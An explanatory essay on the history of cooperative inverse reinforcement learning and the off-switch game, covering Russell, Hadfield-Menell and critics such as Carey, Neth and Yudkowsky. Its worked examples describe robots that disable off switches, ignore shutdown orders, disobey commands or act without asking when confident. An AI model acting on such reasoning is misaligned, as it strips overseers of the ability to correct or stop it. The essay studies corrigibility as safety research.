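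A machine that rewrites its own program is harder to cover in this way. Alan Turing proved that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop, so a general proof about everything the machine might turn into may be impossible. Russell thought the practical question was how far such a machine could depart from its original program as it gained experience, and said that little was known about this. He treated giving a machine good values and keeping them there as two parts of the same research program, but IRL addresses only the first.

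### A new purpose for IRL

In the 1998 paper, the reward function was a fact about an animal or a person, and the purpose of the study was to find it. In the later work on apprenticeship learning, an engineer could give the inferred reward function to a machine, which would then pursue it as its own. The robot Russell described in 2015 watches its owner make coffee, but as he explained on Edge, it "is not learning to desire coffee or tea". If it simply adopted the owner's reward function, it might start drinking the coffee, so it instead learns what the owner wants in order to play its part in satisfying human values.

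The change also means that the machine no longer has a designated expert to learn from. Abbeel and Ng's simulated car could learn to hit other cars because the designer had decided to treat the nasty driver's behavior as correct. A machine learning human values in general cannot treat everything people do as correct, and it has to serve people who disagree with one another. It also has to represent its uncertainty about those values. An engineer in 2000 could stop after finding one reward function that worked, but a cautious machine has to keep track of the plausible alternatives, as in the Bayesian version of IRL from 2007. So Russell was proposing to use IRL for a much harder task than the one he had posed in 1998.

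### How much came from others?

In both of his Edge pieces, Russell credits the problem to Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who had described the instrumental goals of advanced machines in 2007. The 2010 edition of the textbook already cited Omohundro, as well as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky on designing "friendly" AI. Russell therefore knew these arguments about three years before he says he became convinced of the problem's importance, so reading them cannot fully explain why he became convinced. According to the GiveWell notes, he thought the case for waiting had weakened because progress in AI had accelerated and companies now stood to earn billions from small improvements.

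The remedy drew more on Russell's own work, though not all of it was his. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom had reviewed several ways to specify a machine's goals indirectly, and by Russell's account, he saw what IRL could do while talking to Bostrom. Russell's contribution was to connect this discussion to a problem that AI researchers could already state mathematically, test algorithms on, and try to prove theorems about. In February 2014, he had told GiveWell that it would probably take a few years after the retreat to publish a technical framework and get useful results. By January 2015, he was proposing a framework based on a 1998 paper.

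## Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, 2016

Russell's slides for the Puerto Rico meeting mentioned cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in a single line. In June 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) set out the full model as a game between a person and a robot. Dylan Hadfield-Menell was a doctoral student at Berkeley, and his co-authors Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Russell were his advisers.

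Russell pointed out in 2015 that a robot should not adopt its owner's reward function as its own, because it might then want coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this by giving the robot the fixed objective of maximizing its owner's reward. Hadfield-Menell explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that a robot that has watched its owner's morning routine should make the coffee the next day while she washes her face, rather than wash its own face.

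A harder problem is that IRL treats the person as if she were acting alone. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible shows an onlooker very little. If she wanted the robot to take over the job, she would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is, and tell it what to do when the pot has been on the hot plate too long. The robot might ask what a button does, or try making a cup, even if it turned out badly. IRL does not model any of this. If the owner opens the cupboard to show the robot the spare coffee and closes it again, the algorithm can only treat this as a mistake or as evidence that she enjoys opening cupboards. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that language raises the same problem, because a robot that applies plain IRL to its owner's sentences learns how she likes to talk rather than what she is asking for.

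### The rules of the game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore put both the person, H, and the robot, R, into the model. A cooperative IRL game consists of

$$M = \langle S, \{A^H, A^R\}, T, \{\Theta, r\}, P_0, \gamma \rangle.$$

Most of this is an ordinary Markov decision process (MDP) with a second actor. $S$ is the set of world states, and $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions available to the person and the robot. $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ is the probability that their two actions lead from state $s$ to state $s'$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The new part is the reward function $r(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, which depends on a parameter $\theta$ from a set $\Theta$. This parameter represents what the person wants and could be a single number or a long list of weights. $P_0$ is the prior probability distribution over the starting state and $\theta$.

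The game starts with a state and a value of $\theta$ drawn at random from the prior $P_0$. Only the person observes $\theta$, but both the person and the robot know everything else, including the prior. At every step, they both see the current state, choose their actions, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. The robot never observes the reward, since its size could reveal $\theta$.

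Because the two players share a reward, nobody has to add a bonus for teaching or asking questions. A better-informed robot serves the person better, so she gains from teaching and the robot gains from learning. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) attributes the word "cooperative" to this incentive to behave informatively.

A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player. Either policy may depend on everything that has happened so far, and the person's also depends on $\theta$. The best pair maximizes

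$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

where the average also covers the values of $\theta$ that the prior allows. One version of the paper calls this pair the optimal Nash equilibrium. A reviewer, whose report NIPS (2016), the machine learning conference that accepted the paper, later published, objected that the concept belongs to the theory of non-cooperative games. The conference version speaks of an optimal policy pair instead.

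Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their game with the principal–agent problem in economics, in which an employer designs wages so that an employee will work in the employer's interest. Unlike the employee, the robot in the game has no desires of its own, and it can fail the person only through ignorance of $\theta$. This assumes that engineers can give a machine exactly the objective they write down.

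### Two planners reduced to one

Planning for two agents who see different things is extremely hard because each has to consider everything the other might have observed, and what the other might believe about the first agent's observations. General algorithms for such problems can take time that grows as an exponential of an exponential.

A cooperative IRL game is easier because it has only one secret, $\theta$, which never changes. An imaginary coordinator sees everything that both players can see, but not $\theta$. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the person a rule for what to do under each possible $\theta$. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a kitchen. The person wants either a sandwich, made from two units of bread and one of meat, or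 a soup, made from one of bread, one of meat and two of tomato. On each turn, each player can add one ingredient or nothing. The coordinator might tell the robot to add bread, and the person to add bread if she wants the sandwich and tomato if she wants the soup. If she adds tomato, the robot and the coordinator both learn that she wants soup.

The coordinator faces a single-agent problem with a partly hidden state, like the robot with the opaque coffee tin in Russell's 1998 paper. The hidden state is the pair $(s, \theta)$, so there are only $|S| \times |\Theta|$ of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that for any pair of policies in the game, the coordinator has a policy that earns the same reward. It follows that the players can do as well as possible by looking only at the current state and the robot's belief, meaning the probability it assigns to each $\theta$. They can forget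 how they got there. The robot updates its belief $b$ with Bayes' rule whenever the person acts:

$$b_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto b(\theta) \times \Pr(a^H \mid s, b, \theta)$$

The person can do the same calculation, because she knows the prior and has seen the same events. She can therefore choose her actions with their effect on the robot's belief in mind.

One NIPS reviewer thought the proof of this reduction was either wrong or unclear. The result has lasted, however, and Malik and colleagues built their own algorithm on it. They also explain its main weakness, which is that the coordinator has far too many instructions to choose from. The number is

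$$|A^H|^{|\Theta|} \times |A^R|.$$

In the kitchen, each player has four choices, so two recipes give 64 possible instructions and ten recipes give more than four million. Malik and colleagues removed the exponential factor by calculating the person's best action directly for each recipe. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) still describe exact solutions as intractable in general.

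### Paperclips and staples

In the main example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make office supplies, and each moves once. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1 and every value is equally likely at first. The person goes first and makes two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot sees her choice and then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips.

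If the person ignores the robot, she makes two staples when $\theta$ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. One of each is always worth 1, so she has no reason to choose it unless $\theta$ is 0.5, when all three options are equally good.

Suppose the robot uses IRL and expects her to behave this way. If she makes two staples, it concludes that $\theta$ is between 0 and 0.5, with an average of 0.25. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a robot with no further chance to learn should act as if the average of the possible reward functions were the true one. At $\theta = 0.25$, 90 staples are worth 67.5 and 50 of each are worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if she makes two paperclips, and 50 of each if she makes one of each.

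Now take a person with $\theta = 0.49$, who very slightly prefers staples.

| She makes | Value of her items | Robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |
| Two paperclips | 0.98 | 90 paperclips | 44.10 | 45.08 |

She should make one of each. This costs her 0.02 on her own move and gains her 4.10 on the robot's, because the robot learns that she cares about both items almost equally. In general, one of each leads to a total of 51, two staples to $92(1-\theta)$ and two paperclips to $92\theta$. One of each is therefore best when

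$$\frac{41}{92} \leq \theta \leq \frac{51}{92},$$

or from about 0.446 to 0.554. If the robot learns that she is doing this, its own replies remain the best ones, so neither player can improve by changing policy. The example proves that an expert who does the task perfectly may not be giving the best demonstration, even to a robot that expects perfection.

Only about 11 percent of possible people fall in the range, and the average total rises slightly, from 69 to about 69.3. Signaling too often would lower the average, to 68.1 if the person made one of each whenever $\theta$ was between one third and two thirds.

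A reviewer asked whether the result depends on the person and the robot having different abilities. In this example it does, because a robot that could make only two items would gain nothing from knowing that she was nearly indifferent. But Lazarski and Fisac describe a case in which both players have the same moves. They take turns adding blocks to a structure, and the person has one of two target shapes in mind. The first shape requires her next block to go on the side, while for the second, the side and the top are equally good.

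Suppose the robot gives the first shape a probability of 0.2, and the person places her block on the side. A robot using IRL expects someone who wants the second shape to choose the side half the time, so its belief in the first shape rises only to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.5} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The robot then builds the second shape, and no move by the person could have prevented this. But if people who want the second shape always choose the top, which is just as good for them, a block on the side immediately shows that the person wants the first shape. This works only if the robot knows about the habit.

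The theorem about averages also shows how the model differs from the cautious machine in Russell's 2015 slides. A robot that finds a box of old letters and cannot ask about them will throw them out, because the average value of doing so is 0.45. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues added no risk aversion to their model, so the robot holds back only when it can learn something by waiting or asking.

### The navigation experiment

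Calculating every possible signal works for the paperclip example but not for larger problems, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised an approximate method and tested it on a simulated grid. In the first half of each game, a simulated person steers the robot from the middle of the grid by remote control. In the second half, the robot starts from a random square and acts alone. Each square's reward is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 smooth bumps centered at points both players know. Only the person knows the weights, which the experimenters drew at random between −1 and 1.

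The robot always learned by maximum entropy IRL, the method Ziebart and colleagues had used for noisy records of driving. The experimenters varied the demonstration. In the baseline, the person acted as an expert and collected as much reward as possible while steering. In the alternative, she chose the path $\tau$ that maximizes

$$\phi(\tau)^{\top}\theta - \eta \, \lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2.$$

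The first term is the reward along the path, where $\phi(\tau)$ lists the path's feature totals. In the second term, $\phi_\theta$ lists the average totals the robot would expect from someone with her preferences. The number $\eta$ sets how much reward she will give up to match those averages.

Suppose a gardening robot is learning from a person who waters two flower beds, where a minute of watering is worth 1 at the first bed and 0.8 at the second. The person has eight minutes, and walking between the beds takes one. An expert spends all eight at the first bed and earns 8, but the robot learns nothing about the second. If the robot expects a person with these preferences to average five minutes at the first bed and two at the second, she can match that expectation exactly and earn 6.6. With $\eta = 0.2$, the expert path scores only $8 - 0.2 \times (3^2 + 2^2) = 5.4$, so she visits both beds.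 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show a similar pair of paths on their grid. The expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teacher visited both good areas, and the robot learned the rewards much more accurately from the teacher.

They used three measures of success:

- regret, the amount of true reward the robot lost because it planned with its inferred reward function
- the distance between the inferred and true rewards
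- the difference between the paths that the two reward functions make likely, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Over 500 random reward functions, the teaching demonstrations did better than the expert ones on all three measures, with both 3 and 10 features. Every difference was statistically significant ($F > 962$, $p < 0.0001$). On the second and third measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features. The experimenters took this as a sign that simple preferences are easier to teach.

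A second test varied how competent the robot expected the person to be. Regret was lowest at an intermediate level. A robot that expects random behavior learns nothing from a demonstration, and a robot that expects perfection can't tell which reward function is the person's, because many of them lead to the same perfect path.

These results show that teaching can work better than performing the task expertly when the teacher knows how the learner works. They do not show that people teach this way, because the experiment used only simulated humans. The simulation was also given the robot's algorithm and a value of $\eta$ tuned in advance. One reviewer complained about the lack of real data. Another reasonably asked whether the expert did badly only because it gave a single demonstration, since several expert demonstrations from different starting points might have revealed the second good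 area too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues nevertheless advised designers to expect experienced users to depart from expert behavior to teach faster.

### What the model takes for granted

The paper ends by recommending machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along", but none of its theorems proves this convergence. In the paperclip game, the robot learns only a range for $\theta$ before the game ends. A weaker guarantee does follow from the definition of the best pair of policies. If the robot has the option of doing nothing, one possible pair has the person working as she would alone while the robot stays idle. The best pair must do at least as well as this one on average over the prior, although a person with unusual wishes may do worse. Even this guarantee depends on four assumptions.

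The model assumes that the person knows $\theta$. In his 2016 slides, Russell wrote that the human knows the value function. In a later set, *A Brief Summary of Research on Provably Beneficial AI*, he put "knows" in quotation marks. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the assumption's plausibility depends on what $\theta$ stands for. If it is what would really be good for someone, it may stay fixed, but she may not know it. If it is how she feels today, she knows it, but it will change, and the model does not allow for that. A mistake can have lasting effects. Suppose a visitor who has never tasted tea or coffee picks tea at random, when coffee would be worth 10 to her and tea only 6. A robot that treats her choice as informed will bring her tea every morning, and she will lose 4 each time. Hadfield-Menell later worked on a model in which the person discovers her preferences by trying things.

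The best pair also requires both players to follow the same plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that programming a person to do this is "clearly infeasible". If several plans are good, the players may choose different ones, as with the mug and the teacup. Malik and colleagues add that the robot's policy is optimal only if the person never errs, an assumption their own method relaxes.

The loss from a mismatch depends on the signals. If the person with $\theta = 0.49$ ignores signaling and makes two staples, she gets 46.9 instead of 51, no worse than with a robot that uses plain IRL. But suppose someone with $\theta = 0.1$ makes two paperclips as a code for wanting staples. The total is 81.2 if the robot uses the same code, but 9.2 if it interprets the paperclips as a preference for paperclips. In his doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*,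 Hadfield-Menell (2021) found the same pattern in a related game, where communication by code could be optimal but performed arbitrarily badly when the two sides used different codes. Demonstrations carry less information but are more robust, since people can usually do roughly what they want. Filan pointed out that if the person has a keyboard, one solution is for her to type out her reward function and leave the rest to the robot. That would bring back the standard model and all its risks.

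The prior must also give the true $\theta$ a probability above zero, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. Evidence will gradually correct a smaller error, such as a prior that makes the true $\theta$ half as likely as it should be. Hadfield-Menell thinks a prior usually rules out the true $\theta$ because the designers left out a feature. His example is a social media company that measures how much people use its site but not how much they regret using it. In his thesis, he showed that a robot with such a gap in its model of a person's preferences can keep making mistakes however long it watches her. The person needs to know the prior too, since she can't choose a good signal without knowing what the robot already believes.

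A broader prior would help, but it makes the calculations harder. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that the inference methods of 2021 could not track the uncertainty a truly advanced system would need. He saw these games mainly as a tool for analysis, and said that designing current systems as solutions to them would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk.

Finally, the game includes only one person. With two, the players no longer share a reward function, and the people may gain by misleading the robot. Suppose two colleagues value paperclips at 0.4 and 0.75, and the robot asks each for their value and acts on the average. If both are honest, the average is 0.575 and the robot makes 90 paperclips, worth 36 to the first colleague and 67.5 to the second. If the first claims to value paperclips at 0, the average falls to 0.375 and the robot makes 90 staples. These are worth 54 to her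 but only 22.5 to her colleague, and the combined value falls from 103.5 to 76.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending the game to groups with competing objectives, using ideas from mechanism design, the branch of economics concerned with rules that give people no reason to lie.

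## The off-switch game and the objections to it

The coffee robot had a reason to disable its off switch because its calculation treated a shutdown as an accident, like a power cut. But a person who reaches for the switch usually has a reason, and a machine trying to serve her could learn something from her decision. In November 2016, five months after their paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the same four Berkeley researchers posted *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which uses a small model to examine when a robot that can disable its switch would do better to leave it alone.

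### Three moves and a short proof

The game is an assistance game with a single decision. The robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to the person. She knows $U$, but the robot has only a probability distribution over its possible values. The robot moves first and has three choices:

- act at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene, which is worth $U$
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
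- propose the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it, for a value of $U$, or switch the robot off, for a value of 0

A rational person allows the action if $U$ is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. Waiting therefore leads to $U$ or 0, whichever is larger, and is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$ on average. Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0. The same must be true of the averages, so

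$$E[\max(U,0)] \geq \max(E[U],\, 0).$$

The right-hand side is the most the robot can expect without consulting the person. Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

Suppose a household robot is deciding whether to cut back an overgrown hedge. It estimates a 60 percent chance that the owner would be pleased, which would be a gain of 10, and a 40 percent chance that she likes the hedge wild, in which case cutting it would be a loss of 5. The expected value of cutting at once is $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 5 = 4$. If the robot asks first, it cuts the hedge only if she wants it cut, so the expected value of asking is $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 0 = 6$.

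Russell had argued similarly in the 1980s that computation is worthwhile only if it might change the decision. In the off-switch game, the robot gets its information from whether the owner presses the switch. If she pressed it at random, waiting would be worth only a fraction of 4, and the robot would do better to cut the hedge at once. The coffee robot was in this position because its model of the world included a chance of shutdown but didn't connect the shutdown to the quality of its plan.

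In a 2015 paper, Nate Soares and colleagues introduced the word "corrigible" for machines that let people correct them or turn them off, and tried to add this property to a machine with a given utility function. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best this approach could achieve was a machine that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. In the off-switch game, the robot has a positive reason to keep the switch working and no reason to press it.

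### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, whether or not she would like the hedge cut. Waiting is then worth

$$0.6 \times (1-e) \times 10 - 0.4 \times e \times 5 = 6 - 8e.$$

This is more than 4 only if $e$ is below 0.25. If the owner is wrong more often than that, the robot cuts the hedge without asking.

The same calculation works for any belief. Let $G$ be the probability that the action is good times its average value in that case, and let $L$ be the probability that it is bad times the average loss. For the hedge, $G$ is 6 and $L$ is 2. The robot should wait if

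$$e < \frac{\min(G, L)}{G + L}.$$

If the robot becomes 95 percent sure that the owner wants the hedge cut, $G$ rises to 9.5 and $L$ falls to 0.25, so it should wait only for an owner who errs less than about 2.6 percent of the time. If the robot is certain, this limit is zero. The limit never exceeds one half, because the answers of someone who is wrong half the time carry no information. The robot's reason to defer depends on both its uncertainty and its trust in the person's judgment, and without either one, it has no reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. Only the car knows what it should do, so showing the child a big red off switch would be irresponsible.

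People also tend to make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues let $\pi(U)$ be the probability that the person permits an action worth $U$, and assumed that it rises smoothly with $U$. If the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two moves is

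$$\Delta = \sigma^2 \, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C).$$

The slope $\pi'(U)$ measures how strongly the person's decision responds to the value of the action, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The second term is the loss her interventions would cause if she made them at random. The robot waits when its uncertainty multiplied by her responsiveness exceeds that loss.

Some human mistakes weaken the case for waiting more than others. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allowed the robot any belief and the person any pattern of error. They showed that the robot's choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value if good and if bad, and the chance that the person decides correctly in each case. (Their main theorem as printed uses the wrong probability in one place, but the proof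 has the right one.) If the owner forbids a good hedge-cutting with probability $e_1$ and permits a bad one with probability $e_2$, waiting is worth $6 - 6e_1 - 2e_2$. If she approves everything, waiting is worth 4, the same as acting without asking. But if she refuses more than a third of the good proposals, the robot should act without asking, even if she catches every bad one.

A designer cannot solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots that were more uncertain than their evidence warranted. These robots had a stronger incentive to wait but produced less value, and the loss grew with the number of actions they had to choose from. Since overconfident robots are hard to correct, the designer has to get the amount of uncertainty right.

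### What obedience costs

An off switch gives a person only a veto. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), which Russell again co-authored, studies a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. The robot uses IRL to estimate the person's preferences from her orders, then does whatever is best under that estimate. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake. If she does, a robot that sometimes disobeys will serve her better on average. For example, a robot that has learned from a hundred mornings how much its owner likes coffee might recognize a request for tea as a slip of the tongue. As such a robot learns more, it becomes less obedient, and in the long run it follows only the orders that are right.

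All this assumes that the robot has a good model of the person. If the owner asked for tea because she is trying to sleep better, but the robot's list of things she might care about does not include sleep, it will overrule a sensible order. In simulations with ten relevant features, robots whose models lacked some of them disobeyed too often, and could do worse than robots that obeyed blindly. Irrelevant extra features made robots more obedient and did no lasting harm. Milli and colleagues therefore advised designers to include too many features rather than too few.

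They also proposed a trial period. The robot obeys its first ten orders, say, and checks whether its model can make sense of each one separately. If it often cannot, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. In the simulations, this protected people from robots whose models lacked relevant features and did no harm when the model was complete. Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience.

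### When the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, described a robot that would pass this trial and still be dangerous. The robot cannot distinguish a good action from a bad one, so it records both as the same action. During the trial the person always orders the good one, and the robot predicts her orders perfectly. After the trial it does the bad one every time, so if the good action was shutting down, it will never shut down again.

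Carey's main example is a typing error. A risky action is really worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so it is worth either 2 or −50. A safe alternative is worth 1. In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. The robot is uncertain about $\theta$, but it prefers the risky action for both values, so nothing the person tells it about $\theta$ can change its decision. It also ignores an order to shut down. In 5 percent of cases, the error is present and $\theta$ is 1, so the robot loses 50. This is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. Since no strategy can gain more than 2 in any of the other cases, the person would be better off without the robot.

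Uncertainty helps only if the robot thinks the action might be harmful. In the hedge example's terms, the faulty robot has an $L$ of zero, so it should not wait for anyone who might make a mistake.

Hard-wiring the robot to shut down on command helps at first. The person can order the safe action, and then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys, for an average of $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9$. But the robot will avoid situations in which the command works if it can, and then the losses return. Rewarding the robot for shutting down creates new problems. If the reward is large, a robot with the correct reward function will shut down too, and do nothing useful. If the reward exactly matches what the robot expects to get by continuing, a trivial benefit, such as using the off switch's parts for something else, is enough to make it disable the switch.

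In *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), Freedman and Gleave reply that every method can fail if implemented wrongly. That is true, but people need an off switch mainly when something else has gone wrong, and a switch that works only when the robot's model of human preferences is right will tend to fail then. Carey wanted a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the robot has no incentive to remove, even if the rest of its program contains serious errors. He thought such a system could probably be described within the cooperative IRL framework, but he did not build one.

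Freedman and Gleave found that deference is also fragile when the program has no errors. The robot can end up bypassing the person after small changes to three assumptions: there is only one round, the person is rational, and asking her has no downside. Asking about the hedge improves the result by 2, so it is not worthwhile if the interruption sets the owner back by more than that. For the robot that is 95 percent sure, the limit is 0.25. Freedman and Gleave suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since a robot that defers in most cases may still avoid the worst outcomes.

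Whether a person can correct a robot also depends on how the robot interprets the person's behavior. In Lazarski and Fisac's block-building game, the person cannot correct a robot that uses plain IRL in time if it starts out assigning a probability of more than two-thirds to the wrong shape, even though its programming contains no error.

### Learning without deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves pointed out an important limitation of their game, which is that the robot can learn about $U$ only from the person's decision. If it has other sources, it may prefer to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. Suppose the robot could disable its switch, read the owner's old messages, and find out for certain whether she likes the hedge. This would be worth 6, as much as waiting for an owner who never errs. If she errs 10 percent of the time, waiting is worth only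 5.2, so the robot should disable the switch and read the messages as long as doing so lowers the payoff by less than 0.8.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose Machine Intelligence Research Institute works on AI safety, calls this the problem of fully updated deference. The blogger Scott Alexander explains it in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favorite color. Its designers meant it to learn what people want, but by mistake they made it unsure only about the color. When they try to shut it down, they can point out that it still doesn't know the color, but the AI can find out, and then it has no further reason to listen to them. Yudkowsky adds that an AI able to foresee this would protect itself from shutdown before it had learned anything.

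Russell answered these arguments in an exchange that Alexander published. He objected that the AI in the example is certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers gave the truth a prior probability of zero. A machine that starts with a broad prior would gradually converge on what people want, acting cautiously and asking permission as it did so. He also argued that "keep observing" is an action like any other, so the machine can propose it and let people refuse, and has reason to do so unless the observation is guaranteed to be harmless. He added that if the machine ends up with slightly wrong preferences and people get 99.9 percent of the value they could have had, they will probably still be much better off than without it.

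Yudkowsky replied that a machine stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He also expects that any learning rule people can now write down would leave the machine with an estimate far from human values. If someone found the right rule, people would not need to correct the machine, but they still could not correct it if they had made a mistake.

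Alexander concludes that Russell and Yudkowsky disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. The mathematics of IRL partly supports Yudkowsky, because even a broad prior and unlimited observation cannot always separate people's preferences from their mistakes. Russell's 99.9 percent also measures the error by its consequences, which assumes that the error is harmless. But Yudkowsky does not prove that every rule people could write down would lead far from human values. A machine that knew its model of people might be wrong in this way would also remain uncertain after seeing all the evidence, though that would help only if it expected people to decide better than it could.

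The philosopher Sven Neth argues that a machine that learns what people want may still not defer to them, and his argument does not assume that the machine's goal is badly wrong. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025), an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman called Alice. Rob believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average and waiting for her approval is worth 40.5, so Rob should ask. But if there is more than about a 1.2 percent chance that her answer is misleading, because of a bad connection, politeness or self-deception, Rob should book without asking.

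Suppose the chance is 2 percent and Rob listens to Alice without having to obey her. If she refuses, Rob will be about 84 percent sure that she dislikes the hotel. It will book anyway, because she would lose only 5 on average if she dislikes the hotel and gain 45 if she likes it. This is reasonable if Rob's prior is sound but can be disastrous otherwise. Designers make a machine uncertain because they cannot write down the right reward function, and Neth argues that the right prior will probably be just as hard to write down.

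Neth also doubts that every machine would value learning. The theorem assumes that the robot maximizes expected utility and is sure that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. But exact updating is too slow for large problems, and a sensible machine should allow for faults in its own reasoning. Under some theories of rational choice that give extra weight to the worst outcomes, a machine should also avoid information that might mislead it. The proof still works for the cautious robot with the box of old letters, because that robot counts losses double but still maximizes an average.

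### When the robot knows more than the person

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), which Russell co-authored, drops this assumption. In its main example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. An AI assistant has a piece of code written for one of the two versions, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely.

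| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Her computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Her computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, she can judge only by her own version. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses, and on version 2.0 it is worth 2, so she agrees. The overall average is 1. The assistant does better if it waits only when it has the version 2.0 code and runs the version 1.0 code without asking, which loses at most 1. She then knows that the code is version 2.0 whenever the assistant waits, and the average rises to $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75$. So the best assistant in this game sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational and it shares her preferences.

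If the assistant could tell her which code it has, she would make the right choice every time, and the average would rise to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant can always leave the decision to a rational person if it can tell her everything it has observed. But they also find cases in which allowing limited communication, or giving the person more information, makes the assistant defer less. In the file example, waiting is itself a message about the code, and extra information can change which messages are most useful. This is a serious problem for highly capable machines, which may know far more than they can explain.

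### What survives

None of these objections reveals an error in the 2016 theorem. It shows that a machine which maximizes a person's expected utility, and has only the game's three moves, never does better by bypassing her than by waiting. This requires that she judges correctly, knows everything relevant that the machine knows, and can answer without any loss of utility. Waiting is strictly better if the machine is uncertain whether the action would be good or bad. If she sometimes errs, waiting remains better until her errors exceed a calculable limit. The theorem does not show that uncertainty about human preferences guarantees a working off switch.

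The converse has held up better. A machine that is certain of its action's value gains nothing by waiting, and has something to lose if the person might be wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a version of this for a robot that estimates a person's preferences from her messages. If her rationality is limited, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain. The result supports Russell's criticism of machines with fixed objectives more than it supports his remedy.

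High stakes can strengthen the incentive to wait. Suppose an action has a 99 percent chance of gaining 10 and a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000. Under the hedge formula, the robot should wait even for someone who is wrong 49 percent of the time. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a related point about existential catastrophe, which would defeat many of the goals a machine might have. In his view, arguments that such a machine would resist shutdown need further assumptions about its goals. But a machine will be cautious in this way only if its model includes the possible disaster, and Carey's faulty robot calculated an expected gain of 54 from an action that would lose 50.

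Other researchers have looked for deference that does not depend on uncertainty. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the machine separate utility functions, ranked by priority, and proves that the machine is corrigible in a version of the game with hidden information. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) alters a given goal so that the machine accepts shutdown without trying to prevent or cause it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that AI systems usually treat their goals as settled, in which case the theorem would not apply to them. It also mentions the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's competing view that rewarding deference in training could make it a stable habit.

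## The founding of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2016

The University of California, Berkeley announced the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (CHAI) on August 29, 2016, according to CHAI's *UC Berkeley Launches Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2016). This was three months before Russell and his colleagues posted the off-switch game. Until then, Russell had paid for his safety research with a few grants to himself and his students. The center gave him five years of funding and seven fellow investigators at three universities.

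### Why one funder paid for it

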